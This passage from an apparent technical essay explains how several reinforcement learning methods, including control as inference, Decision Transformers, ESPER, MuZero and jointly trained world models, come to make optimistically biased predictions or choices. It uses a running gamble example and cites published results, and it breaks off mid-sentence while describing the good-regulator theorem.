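If both actions in the gamble start out equally likely, gambling and winning gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.050, gambling and losing gets 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.018 = 0.008, and playing safe gets 0.5 × 0.050 = 0.025. Rescaling these weights to sum to 1 gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30. The agent therefore gambles 70% of the time and earns 0.58 per play on average, when it could earn 1 by always playing safe.

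The method works better when each action has only one possible result. Conditioning on success then changes only the agent's beliefs about its own actions, making the more rewarding ones more likely. In the gamble, it also changes the agent's beliefs about the draw, which the agent does not control.

### The optimistic value

In longer tasks the agent works backwards from the last step, computing the value of an action from the values of the states it leads to. This calculation is called a backup. Let V(s) be the logarithm of the probability that every step from state s onwards is optimal, and let Q(s, a) be the same quantity after taking action a. For the remaining steps all to be optimal, the present step must be optimal and so must everything after the next state s′:

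exp Q(s, a) = exp r(s, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp V(s′)

Taking logarithms gives

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + ln E[ exp V(s′) ].

An ordinary value function has E[V(s′)] in place of the last term. The two terms are equal when only one next state is possible, because the logarithm then undoes the exponential. When the possible next states differ in value, the new term is larger. Levine calls the resulting values optimistic, since one very good outcome can dominate the calculation even if very bad ones are likely.

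We can use the original rewards for the gamble, since subtracting 4 lowers the value of both actions equally. Winning leads to a state worth 4 and losing to a state worth 0, so the risky action is worth ln(0.1 × e⁴ + 0.9 × e⁰) = 1.85. The safe action is worth 1.

Bayes' rule also gives the forecast behind this number:

P(s′ | s, a, all O = 1) = P(s′ | s, a) exp V(s′) / E[ exp V ]

These probabilities are the posterior dynamics, which describe how the agent predicts the world will respond, given that everything goes well. They are the true dynamics with an exponential tilt. In the gamble, the chance of a win under them is 0.86, the same as for Caplin and Leahy's wishful agent with a cost weight of 1.

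Of the gambles that count as successes, 86% are wins, so 0.86 is the correct probability of a win given success. The agent goes wrong only when it uses this figure, or the corresponding value of 1.85, to decide whether to gamble. The formula still contains the true chance of winning, 0.1, so the result of the test of cutting the prize from 4 to 2 depends on which probability we check. The posterior chance of a win falls from 0.86 to 0.45, but P(s′ | s, a) stays at 0.1.

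Levine's method can also divide every reward by a number α, called the temperature, which corresponds to the cost weight in Caplin and Leahy's model. Lowering α brings the agent closer to an ordinary reward maximiser in a world without chance, but in the gamble it makes the optimism worse. At α = 0.1, the method values the risky action at 3.77.

### Levine's diagnosis and repair

Levine traces the problem to the unrealistic assumption that the agent can choose both its actions and how the world responds to them, with a penalty for departing from the true dynamics. In the gamble, the agent "chooses" a winning chance of 0.86, which would give it 3.43 on average, minus a penalty of 1.58 for moving so far from the true chance of 0.1, leaving 1.85. An agent with even a little of this control would use it to remove unlikely disasters from its risky plans.

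The repair takes this power away. Levine first writes down the trajectories that are available to an agent that controls only its actions:

q(τ) = P(s₁) Π P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) π(aₜ | sₜ)

The transition probabilities here are the true ones, and only the policy π is free. The agent then looks for the π that brings q as close as possible to the distribution conditioned on success, measuring the distance by relative entropy. The transition probabilities appear in both distributions and cancel, so the agent has to maximise

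E[ Σ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − ln π(aₜ | sₜ) ) ].

This is the expected reward plus a bonus for variety, since −ln π is large for actions that the policy rarely takes. Working backwards from the last step gives

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ V(s′) ]

V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) ).

The average over next states is now an ordinary one. The exponential remains only in the sum over actions, where optimism does no harm because the agent can choose its action.

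| Method | Temperature | Chance of a win it plans with | Value of the risky action | Share of plays it gambles | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact conditioning on success | 1 | 0.86 | 1.85 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Exact conditioning on success | 0.1 | almost 1 | 3.77 | almost 1 | 0.40 |
| Levine's repair | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| Levine's repair | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.002 | 1.00 |

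The repaired agent's forecast is accurate, but it still gambles on 35% of plays at a temperature of 1. It chooses poorly because its objective rewards variety in its actions. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) proves that an agent of this kind with a fixed temperature never stops trying inferior actions, however much experience it has, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

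Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, show that the original method and the repaired one belong to a single family, indexed by a number η that sets the attitude to risk. For the gamble, the value of the risky action is

−(1/η) ln E[ exp(−η r) ].

The value approaches 0.40 as η approaches 0, which gives the repaired agent, and 1.85 as η approaches −1, which gives an agent that conditions exactly on success. A positive η makes the agent avoid risk, and at η = 1 the value is 0.10. In a deterministic environment, all agents in this family have the same optimal policy. The formula is the exponential objective of risk-sensitive control.

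*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) calls the problem "optimistic inference" and describes another correction, which Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues proposed in 2024. This correction adds a term that penalises plans that depend on luck.

### When the repair is relaxed

Levine's repair fixes the dynamics at their true values, but an agent usually has to estimate them. It is then uncertain about both the outcomes and their probabilities. A common shortcut, called a mean-field factorisation, approximates the joint distribution over the unknowns by treating its parts as independent.

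Kandemir and Çelikok analyse a control-as-inference agent that keeps Levine's constraint. Only its policy is free, and it plans with its average estimate of the dynamics. In an appendix, they note that under a mean-field factorisation without the constraint, the agent's planning dynamics involve a geometric mean instead of the ordinary average and tilt towards states of high value.

For example, an agent might have knowledge of the odds equivalent to a record of one win and nine losses, so that its average estimate of the probability of winning is 0.1. The geometric means are 0.059 for a win and 0.895 for a loss, which on their own would make the agent slightly pessimistic. But the calculation also multiplies them by e⁴ and e⁰ respectively. After rescaling so that the two sum to 1, the forecast of a win is 0.78.

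A full mean-field calculation also adjusts the agent's record of the odds to fit the trajectory it has just imagined. If the agent repeats both steps until the numbers settle, its forecast of a win rises to 0.90, and its estimate of the machine's odds rises from 0.10 to 0.17, although it has not played again. Exact conditioning on success also raises the estimate to 0.17 when the agent is this unsure of the odds. In the earlier examples, only a forecast made for planning was wrong, but an agent that stored the 0.17 estimate would have a biased belief about the machine itself, which it could carry into its next decision. It can avoid this by updating its record only from real plays.

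### Asking a sequence model for a high return

Chen, Lu and colleagues introduced the Decision Transformer in 2021. It trains a transformer, the type of sequence-predicting network behind language models, to predict the actions in records of past play. At each step, a record lists the state, the action and the return, which is the total reward from that step to the end. To use the trained network, an operator enters a desired return, and the network outputs the action that would usually appear in a record with that return. It does not need a value function or a world model.

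By Bayes' rule, the network is learning

P(a | s, R) ∝ P(R | s, a) P(a | s),

where R is the return. Suppose that the records of the gamble come from a player who chose at random. Only the risky action ever returned 4, so if the operator asks for 4, the network always gambles and earns 0.4 on average. If the operator asks for 1, it always plays safe and earns 1. Asking for more produces less.

The odds have no effect on this choice. If the risky action won only once in a million plays, a network with enough data would still take it whenever the operator asked for a return of 4. Control as inference is less extreme. It weighs every outcome by the exponential of its reward, so it would value the same action at almost 0 and choose the safe one, whereas the Decision Transformer conditions on the requested return and excludes every record with a different one.

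*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives a three-action example in which a modest request also fails. One action always gives a return of 1. Another gives 1 about half the time but averages −2.5. If the records come from a random player, the second action accounts for a third of those with a return of 1. A network asked for a return of 1 therefore chooses that action a third of the time and averages −0.17. More data would only make the network's estimate of that fraction more precise.

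Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, show how a related system makes the same mistake with accurate predictions. The Trajectory Transformer has a world model because it learns to predict states and rewards as well as actions. It chooses by generating possible continuations and keeping those with the highest predicted return. In their example, one action leads to 10 or −10 with equal probability, for an average of 0, and the other leads to 6 or 4, for an average of 5. The model can predict all four outcomes correctly, but the search picks the first action because its best continuation is worth 10.

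Villaflor and colleagues argue that these systems treat states and actions as the same kind of item in a sequence, although an agent controls its actions and has only limited influence over the states that follow. Levine identifies a similar problem in control as inference.

### Conditioning on something other than luck

Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and perfectly learned conditional probabilities, a network can reliably achieve a goal if and only if knowing that a trajectory achieved the goal doesn't change the probability of each state given the earlier states and actions. In the gamble, the chance of a win after the risky action is 0.1, but among trajectories that returned 4 it is 1, so the network can't reliably achieve a return of 4. The theorem requires a goal for which conditioning on success leaves the dynamics unchanged, whereas Levine holds the dynamics fixed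 during the calculation.

Their remedy, ESPER, replaces the return in the records with an average. One network sorts the recorded trajectories into groups. Part of its training objective rewards groups that help predict the agent's actions, and another part penalises groups that help a second network predict what the environment did next. The groups therefore come to reflect the agent's behaviour and not its luck. ESPER then computes the average return of each group and trains a Decision Transformer on those averages. In the gamble, the ideal groups would be "risky", with an average of 0.4, and "safe", with an average of 1. When given the highest average in the records, 1, as its target, the Decision Transformer then chooses the safe action.

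Paster and colleagues tested this on three games of chance. The three-action gamble was the simplest. In Connect Four, the opponent failed to play in the rightmost column 20% of the time, and some records came from a player who exploited this by always playing there. The third game was a simplified version of the tile puzzle 2048. They compared ESPER with the Decision Transformer and Conservative Q-Learning, which learns action values from records and so averages over luck. The best possible score in each game was 1.

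| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble with three actions | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The results for the gamble and 2048 fit the theory. Increasing the 2048 data from 5% to 100% of 5 million steps did not help the Decision Transformer, but it brought ESPER closer to its target return. The Connect Four result is harder to interpret because the Decision Transformer's best average is 0.2 in the paper's text and 0.8 in its results table. If the higher figure is correct, the Decision Transformer beat Conservative Q-Learning. ESPER may fail where a good model of the environment is hard to learn, its training is sensitive to settings, and Paster and colleagues tested it only on goals stated as returns.

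### Planning for an uncooperative world

SPLT, a system by Villaflor and colleagues, instead uses one transformer to model the agent's behaviour and another to model the world's response. Each has a small set of discrete codes, which are meant to represent intentions such as following a car closely or turning at a junction. The planner tries every pairing of an agent code with a world code, at most 256 in all, and chooses the behaviour with the best worst-case return.

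The first test of SPLT used a simulated car that follows another along a straight road. Half the time the leading car brakes hard at the last possible moment, and otherwise it speeds away. The agent can't tell in advance which will happen. It earns reward for distance travelled and loses 100 if it crashes. A Decision Transformer conditioned on the highest return in the data crashed every time the leading car braked and scored 28.5. With a lower target, the average return of the best controller in the data, it avoided crashes and scored 68.9, and with a target tuned by hand it scored 73.4. SPLT never crashed and scored 78.5, close to the best controller's 78.6.

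The evidence from more realistic driving is weaker. On a benchmark in a town absent from the training data, the Decision Transformer with the highest target completed 92.0% of routes, compared with 95.3% for plain imitation of the records and 96.3% for SPLT. The Decision Transformer's result varied by 7 points between training runs. The Trajectory Transformer completed 89.0%, and a method that learns action values did best at 99.0%. On a harder benchmark with lane changes and motorways, the Decision Transformer with the highest target had 1.7 collisions per kilometre, slightly fewer than SPLT's 1.9, and the version with a hand-tuned target had the best overall score. Villaflor and colleagues suspect that optimism caused the extra failures on the first benchmark, but did not isolate it as the cause.

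### Biased predictions and biased choices

A larger prize in the gamble helps separate errors of prediction from errors of choice. The safe action is best when the prize is 4, and the risky action is best when it is 40. The table assumes that each system has learned its records perfectly.

| System | Chance of a win it predicts | Choice for a prize of 4 | Choice for a prize of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
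| Accurate reward maximiser | 0.10 | safe | risky |
| Decision Transformer, asked for the highest return | makes no prediction | risky | risky |
| Trajectory Transformer, searching for the highest return | 0.10 | risky | risky |
| ESPER, asked for the highest average return | 0.10, used only in training | safe | risky |
| SPLT, planning for the worst case | treats both outcomes as possible | safe | safe |

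The Trajectory Transformer's forecast stays at 0.10 whatever the prize, so its beliefs are unbiased by the definition of wishful thinking. Its search, however, makes it act as if it could pick the outcome of the draw. SPLT errs on the side of caution, refusing a gamble worth four times the safe payment. This caution comes from its planning rule and may be sensible when driving a car.

The Decision Transformer acts as if it were certain of winning, but it may contain no estimate of its chances, like an agent that stores only action values.

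Paster and colleagues also found evidence that biased predictions and biased choices can share a cause. They trained several versions of their system on the three-action gamble and measured how well a network could predict the environment's next state when given a trajectory's group. The versions whose groups were more informative about chance outcomes earned less reward.

The distinction between the two kinds of error disappears if designers also learn the world model from the selected records. The machine paid out every time in the trajectories that returned 4, so a model fitted only to these would predict a win with probability 1. A planner using that model would gamble even if it averaged correctly over the predicted outcomes.

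## Training the world model and the policy on one objective

Designers usually train a world model to predict accurately and then let the policy use it. Some instead adjust the model according to how well the agent performs when using it, so reward directly influences the predictions. They do this because better predictions don't always lead to better choices.

### When better predictions give worse control

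Suppose one model of the gamble puts the chance of a win at 0.26 and another puts it at 0.001. Models are usually trained to maximize the likelihood, the probability they give to what actually happened. The first model scores better, with an average log-likelihood of −0.41 against −0.69 for the second. But under the first model, the gamble's expected payoff is 4 × 0.26 = 1.04, which is more than the 1 from playing safe. An agent that uses this model therefore gambles and earns an average of 0.4 per play, while an agent that uses the second model plays safe and earns 1.

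Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* and looked for it in two simulated tasks. They trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 of a running robot called the half-cheetah, then measured how much reward a planner earned with each. The planner tended to earn more with models that had a higher likelihood on data from expert runs. They found no clear trend when likelihood was measured on data spread across all possible situations.

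When the cart-pole models learned from the widely spread data, the planner's reward also peaked at a very different time from the models' accuracy on held-out data. That accuracy was still improving slowly after 500 passes through the training data.

In their most direct test, they took one cart-pole model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its weights, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, and the likelihood rose slightly. The planned movements looked much the same except at one moment, when a small error in the model changed what the planner did. This shows that a damaging error can have almost no effect on the usual objective, but not that ordinary training often produces one.

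Lambert and colleagues tried giving more weight to training data near the path that an expert would take. This helped the cart-pole agent learn from small datasets. But the method requires knowing the best path in advance, and performance fell when the data lay too close to that path, because the planner's noisy movements took it off the path.

### Matching values instead of outcomes

A more thorough remedy is to require a model to give the right values, whatever it predicts about individual outcomes. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define this using the calculation that a planner repeats at every step:

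T v(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

The policy supplies the action a, the model supplies the reward r and the next state s′, and v is any function that assigns a number to each state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if this calculation gives the same result under both models for every state and for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose the machine in the gamble can draw a red ball that pays 4, a blue ball that pays 2 or a white ball that pays nothing. It draws red 10% of the time and white 90% of the time, so the risky action is worth 0.4 on average. A model that predicts blue 20% of the time and never red also values the action at 0.4, so it is value equivalent for these payoffs. So is any model that gives red a probability r between 0 and 0.1 and blue a probability of 0.2 − 2r.

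If the model must also give the right value when blue pays nothing, then 4 times the chance of red must equal 0.4. The chance of red must therefore be 0.1 and the chance of blue 0, so only the true model gives the right value under both sets of payoffs.

Grimm and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If a model matches two functions, it automatically matches every weighted sum of them, so a new function narrows the choice only if it isn't such a sum. With S states, A actions, m sufficiently different policies and k independent functions, the models that remain have at most

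S × (S × A − m × k)

free numbers. In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, an unrestricted transition model has 360 free numbers. Matching 4 policies and 5 functions leaves at most 200, and matching 4 policies and 10 functions leaves none, so only the true model qualifies. Ten functions with a single policy still leave up to 300, because one policy provides little information about the actions it doesn't take.

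Short of this point, value equivalence appeals to engineers because a network too small to represent the whole environment may still be able to represent a value-equivalent model. Grimm and colleagues also prove that training such a network to maximize likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model even when the network can represent one.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) loosens the requirement further by requiring a model to match only the true value functions of policies instead of arbitrary functions. Many different models can qualify, even if every policy is in the set. Planning with any of them still gives an optimal policy for the real environment, as long as the model gets the value right for every deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state.

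### What MuZero's model learns

MuZero, which plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games, learns a model of this general kind. The model turns the current state into a list of numbers, and a learned function predicts the next list and the reward for each action. Another function estimates a value and a policy from each list. To choose a move, MuZero searches through sequences of actions inside this model.

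One combined loss trains all the parts together by comparing the predicted rewards, values and policies with what happened in real play and with the results of the search. The original objective does not include predicting the next board or screen.

*Proper Value Equivalence* shows that, for a simplified version of this loss and under a mild assumption about errors in the value estimates, the square of the model's value-equivalence error for MuZero's current policy is at most a constant times the average loss. Driving the loss down therefore makes the model's value for that policy more accurate, but the guarantee of optimal planning requires accurate values for every deterministic policy.

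In the gamble, if an agent always plays safe, a model can match the value of its policy while predicting that the risky action wins 90% of the time. The loss does not correct this prediction, and an agent that planned freely with the model would switch to gambling.

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how serious this weakness is in practice. They trained 30 agents on cart-pole, 30 on a simulated moon landing and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a given state and sequence of actions, they measured the absolute difference between the model's predicted reward and the actual reward from the environment.

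When the model evaluated the agent's own policy, its errors were close to zero over short sequences but grew with length, even within the 5 or 10 steps that training had covered. Across all possible sequences of 8 actions in cart-pole, and of 4 in the other two tasks, the model made larger errors on sequences the agent was less likely to choose. Models from early in training also made large errors when evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later, although this was less clear in Breakout.

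They then checked whether search could find a good policy using the learned model alone. MuZero's search normally starts from a policy prior, the policy network's weighting of which actions to try. They replaced it with equal weights for all actions, and estimated values by playing out random moves inside the model so that the value network played no part. For comparison, they also planned with the real environment's rules in place of the model. In cart-pole the learned model did much worse than the real rules, and in the other two tasks the search failed completely.

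The prior hides this fault by steering the search towards actions that the agent already tends to take, which the model predicts best. In cart-pole, He and colleagues found that the model's errors were smaller along the sequences that a search with the prior visited. In the gamble, a prior that strongly favours playing safe would keep the search from spending much time on the false 90%.

Planning with the prior beat the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. He et al. speculate that the model helps mainly by giving the agent a richer way to represent values and policies. Their three environments are small and have no randomness, and they warn against applying the results to systems that train with additional losses.

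### Errors with no preferred direction

He and colleagues report absolute errors, which don't show whether the model's predictions were too optimistic. Value equivalence itself doesn't push a model toward optimism. If a model is value equivalent for every policy, no plan looks better in it than it is, because the model's errors must cancel out. *Proper Value Equivalence* illustrates this with a four-room grid, where a learned model allowed diagonal moves that the real grid forbids but still gave every policy its correct value.

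Such a model can also predict any behaviour for features that don't affect reward, such as the background of an image. This is selective modelling. The model that predicts blue balls is more concerning because it overestimates the chance of winning, at 0.2 instead of 0.1. But if the machine had a ball that paid 40, a model could put the chance of that ball at 0.01 and predict no other wins, which would underestimate the chance of winning. The goal affects which mistakes the model can make, but it doesn't bias them towards good outcomes.

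A similar loss can produce a definite error that still isn't wishful. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, study models that generate random outcomes. Suppose that training draws one outcome from the model and one from the real machine, and penalises the squared difference between their payoffs. If the model predicts a win with probability p, the two draws disagree with probability

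0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

Each disagreement adds 4² = 16 to the loss, so the loss is lowest when p is 0. The trained model predicts that the machine never pays out.

Voelcker and colleagues prove that losses of this kind generally favour models with too little randomness. If the true chance of a win were 0.6, the same loss would push p to 1. If the prize of 4 were moved from red to white, the model would still predict that red never appears, so the error does not come from wanting an outcome. Their correction draws several outcomes from the model and subtracts the variance of those outcomes' values from the loss. This brings the best p back to 0.1.

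MuZero's usual model avoids the problem because it predicts a single next state. It can represent the gamble's result as one state worth 0.4, neither a win nor a loss. This fused state contains no estimate of the odds that could be biased.

### Choosing the dynamics that raise reward

Biased predictions do appear when training adjusts the model to raise expected reward. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, wanted to remove objective mismatch by giving the model and the policy the same objective. They assume that all rewards are positive. Write p(τ) for the probability of a trajectory τ when the policy acts in the real environment, q(τ) for its probability when the same policy acts in the learned model, and R(τ) for its total reward. The logarithm of the expected reward is then

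ln Σ p(τ) R(τ) = ln Σ q(τ) × [ p(τ) R(τ) / q(τ) ] ≥ Σ q(τ) ln[ p(τ) R(τ) / q(τ) ].

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. The right-hand side is the shared objective. It never exceeds the left-hand side, so it can't overestimate the reward the policy would actually earn, however far training raises it.

To find the best model for a given policy, we look for the q that makes the two sides equal. That requires the quantity in square brackets to be the same for every trajectory, so q must be proportional to p times R:

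q*(τ) = p(τ) R(τ) / Σ p(τ′) R(τ′)

The best model under this objective is therefore the real dynamics with every trajectory reweighted by its reward, which Eysenbach and colleagues call optimistic dynamics. They state the result for their main objective, but their proof covers a tighter version, for which they had not yet found a practical algorithm. The two versions are the same when there is only one step, as in the gamble.

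If a loss in the gamble pays 0.1 instead of 0, all rewards are positive. A win then gets a weight of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 and a loss gets 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The learned chance of a win is 0.4 / 0.49, or about 0.82, although the true chance is still 0.10. If the prize falls to 2, the learned chance falls to 0.69. If the prize of 4 moves to the white ball and red pays 0.1, the model's estimate for red drops from 0.82 to 0.003. This is wishful thinking by both tests, and the estimate of 0.82 is close to the 0.86 that control as inference gives when it conditions on success.

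Conditioning on success multiplies each probability by the exponential of the reward, so adding a constant to every payoff changes nothing. Training the world model and the policy on one objective instead multiplies each probability by the reward itself, so adding a constant can change what the model learns. Adding 1 to every payoff lowers the learned chance of a win from 0.82 to 0.34, although it does not change the choice between the two actions.

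### The corrected reward

Eysenbach and colleagues anticipate the objection that an optimistic model would make the policy overconfident. They reply that the policy should not maximise the ordinary reward inside the model. For a single step, the shared objective gives it a corrected reward:

ln r + ln( p / q )

The second term is negative for outcomes that the model makes too likely. The two terms add up to ln 4 + ln(0.1 / 0.82) = −0.71 for a win and ln 0.1 + ln(0.9 / 0.18) = −0.71 for a loss. The exponential of −0.71 is 0.49, which is the true average reward of gambling. This is less than the safe payment of 1, so the agent plays safe.

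The true chance of a win is 0.10 in every row of this table, which shows what the model would learn for different payoffs.

| Payoffs (win, loss, safe) | Learned chance of a win | Value of gambling, ordinary reward | Value of gambling, corrected reward | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0.1, 1 | 0.82 | 3.28 | 0.49 | safe |
| 2, 0.1, 1 | 0.69 | 1.41 | 0.29 | safe |
| 5, 1.1, 2 | 0.34 | 2.41 | 1.49 | safe |
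| 40, 0.1, 1 | 0.98 | 39.1 | 4.09 | risky |

The agent would gamble in all four cases with the ordinary reward, but with the corrected reward it chooses correctly every time, even though its world model is badly wrong.

The correction requires the ratio p / q, but the agent doesn't know p. Eysenbach and colleagues estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell real transitions from the model's. A perfect classifier would give a ratio of 0.12 for a win, and multiplying the model's probability of 0.82 by this ratio gives the true probability, 0.10. The agent would then have the true odds, split between two networks, but someone who examined only the world model would find a wishful belief. If the classifier is imperfect, the objective may no longer be a lower bound on the true reward.

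The logarithm of the reward also matters. VMBPO, an earlier method, also trains the model and policy together and includes a correction, but it maximises the exponential of the total reward. In the gamble, this gives the risky action a value of 1.86, so the agent takes it. In a small three-state test, Eysenbach and colleagues found that VMBPO learned to head for a slightly higher reward even though wind could blow it away half the time, while their method chose the better, steadier option.

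Their other small experiments mostly fit the theory. On a 10-by-10 grid where random noise moves the agent to neighbouring squares, their method solved the task faster than Q-learning with a perfect model. In the learned model, the noise moved the agent towards the goal. They suggest this optimism helped the agent explore, but the experiment doesn't isolate it as the cause. Reusing the optimistic model sped up learning for goals similar to the original one and didn't slow it for different goals.

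They also restricted the model to making the same prediction for every square in a 3-by-3 block, which blurred the positions of obstacles. The corrected reward steered the policy away from squares where the model was unreliable. Without the correction, the agent tried to walk through a wall and never reached the goal.

For larger robot tasks, however, they removed the correction from the policy's reward because it hurt performance. The correction penalises the policy for going where the model is wrong, which is often where the agent has most to learn. Without it, the policy maximises the ordinary reward inside a model that training has pushed towards high value, so the argument that the agent's choices are protected from this bias no longer applies.

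This version still worked well. On three locomotion tasks it roughly matched MBPO, a strong method that trains its model by maximum likelihood, and it beat MBPO on all four manipulation tasks. But the learned physics were sometimes wrong in the agent's favour. In one task, the model predicted that a puck would move towards the robot's arm before the arm touched it. In another, it made the half-cheetah more likely to stay upright after tripping than it really was.

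The theory predicts an accurate model in these tasks, because the physics are deterministic and reweighting has no effect when only one outcome is possible. Eysenbach and colleagues attribute the distortion to the network's limited capacity, which makes predictable physics look random and so allows optimistic predictions. The same would apply to any environment too complex for the model to represent exactly.

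### Protecting the predictor from the policy

The Dreamer family of agents trains the world model and the policy side by side but gives them different objectives. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the world model learns from real data. The policy (actor) and the value function (critic) then learn from "imagined" trajectories, which the model generates. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls this joint optimisation, but its algorithm gives each of the three parts its own loss and update.

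The actor may still need to send its gradient through the model. A robot that chooses how hard to push can learn by calculating how a slightly harder push would change the predicted reward, and that calculation passes through the model's predictions. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) uses this method for continuous actions. This calculation need not change the model, because the training process can apply the result to the actor's weights alone. *DreamFormer* (2026), a system for robots that follow spoken or written instructions, sends the actor's gradient through the model but keeps the model fixed "to prevent agent gradients from modifying its learned representations". *Dream to Generalize* (2025) also keeps its world model fixed while training the actor and critic.

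*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) adds a second barrier. Its world model is a transformer that predicts video from images and actions, and the agent's task enters through separate "agent tokens". These tokens receive information from the images and actions but pass none back, so the video prediction depends on the agent's actions but not directly on its task. Later reinforcement learning on imagined trajectories updates only the small networks that output the policy and the value, while the transformer stays frozen.

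Hiding the task from the predictor guards against a mistake that can occur without reward gradients. Suppose people labelled records of the gamble afterwards and gave the task "win the prize" to the plays that won. A model that could see the task would learn to predict a win whenever it was given that task, even if it were trained only for accuracy.

These designs leave objective mismatch unsolved. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that researchers now recreate the mismatch when they rank world models by the visual quality of their generated video. Many successors of MuZero have moved towards a compromise. Voelcker and colleagues describe systems that keep a value-based loss and add a second loss, which trains the model to predict its own encoding of the actual next state.

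A protected model can still mislead the policy. Eysenbach and colleagues found that MBPO's value estimates grew very large on a drawer-opening task, which they interpreted as a sign that the policy was exploiting errors in its model. Because the policy searches for high predicted reward, maximisation bias can inflate value estimates even if the model is unbiased.

The policy also affects the model through the data it collects, even when the model is protected from reward gradients. If the model starts with an estimate of 0.3 for the chance of a win, the agent gambles, sees mostly losses and lowers the estimate. If the model starts at 0.01, the agent plays safe and, unless it explores, never gathers the evidence that would raise the estimate to 0.1, so the estimate stays too pessimistic.

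## What training on many goals forces an agent to encode

Shielding a predictor from reward is one way to keep its predictions accurate. Training an agent on many different goals might have a similar effect, because a bias that is harmless under one goal usually hurts the agent's performance under another.

Suppose a network chooses as if the chance of winning the gamble were 0.2, when it is 0.1. This does no harm when the prize is 4. When the prize is 7, the network gambles because 7 × 0.2 = 1.4, and it earns 0.7 on average instead of 1. An estimate of 0.01 does no harm at either prize, but at a prize of 40 it makes the network turn down a gamble worth 4 on average.

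The more prizes the network has to handle, the closer its estimate must be to 0.1. Grimm and colleagues' value-equivalence results rest on similar reasoning, since a model that gives the right values for enough different payoffs must be the true one.

Several theorems show that if an agent does well on a large enough family of goals, its policy must contain enough information to work out how the environment behaves.

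### The good regulator theorem

The claim that good control requires a model dates back at least to 1970, when Conant and Ashby published the good regulator theorem in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem proves much less than that title claims. They say it shows that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, which Conant and Ashby interpret as the model.

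But a deterministic policy can take the same action in every state. In the gamble, always playing safe gives the most predictable result, a reward of 1 every time. This rule would count as a model of the machine, even though it would be the same whatever the odds.

Richens and colleagues set out to prove that an agent can't achieve many different goals without representing the world. They were arguing against a view the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991, that the world is its own best model and an agent can behave intelligently by reacting to the world without representing it.

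### Environments, goals and failure rates

The environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that don't change over time. The agent sees the whole state, and some sequence of actions can take it from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal as an input, and the environment has no reward function.

A simple goal specifies a set of states or actions and whether the agent must reach one of them now, at the next step, or eventually. Simple goals combine into sequences, in which the agent must achieve each sub-goal before the next, and into lists of alternatives, of which the agent needs to achieve only one. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

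For example, suppose a maintenance robot has to deal with a faulty machine. It can repair the machine, which takes a fixed series of actions that must each have the right result, or it can find an engineer and raise the alarm. To choose well, the robot needs to know how likely the repair is to go wrong and how likely the robot is to find an engineer.

Richens and colleagues describe an agent's competence with two numbers, a maximum depth n and a failure rate δ. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best possible robot deals with the faulty machine 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must do so at least 72% of the time. They assume that the agent's policy is deterministic, but they assume nothing about its architecture, its training or the consistency of its preferences.

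A world model here is an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P . They prove that the policy of any such agent determines a world model whose errors satisfy

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with P = 0.3 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the fraction under the square root at depth 51 is 0.42 / 45, so the error is at most 0.097. At depth 501, the error is at most 0.031.

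| True probability | Largest error, depth 51 | Largest error, depth 501 | Largest error, depth 5,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.097 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| 0.01 | 0.021 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

As events get rarer, the absolute error shrinks but the relative error grows. At depth 51, the error bound for a transition that happens 1% of the time is twice its probability, so the agent may act as if the transition never happens. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with limited foresight needs to learn only the more common transitions.

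Depth can also make up for poor performance. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but if it does this for every goal up to depth 501, its policy still determines the probability of 0.3 to within 0.092.

### Reading a probability from the agent's choices

The proof is a procedure for extracting the model. Suppose an observer wants to know how often action a in state s leads to state s′. A single try consists of going to s, taking action a and seeing whether the next state is s′. The observer gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

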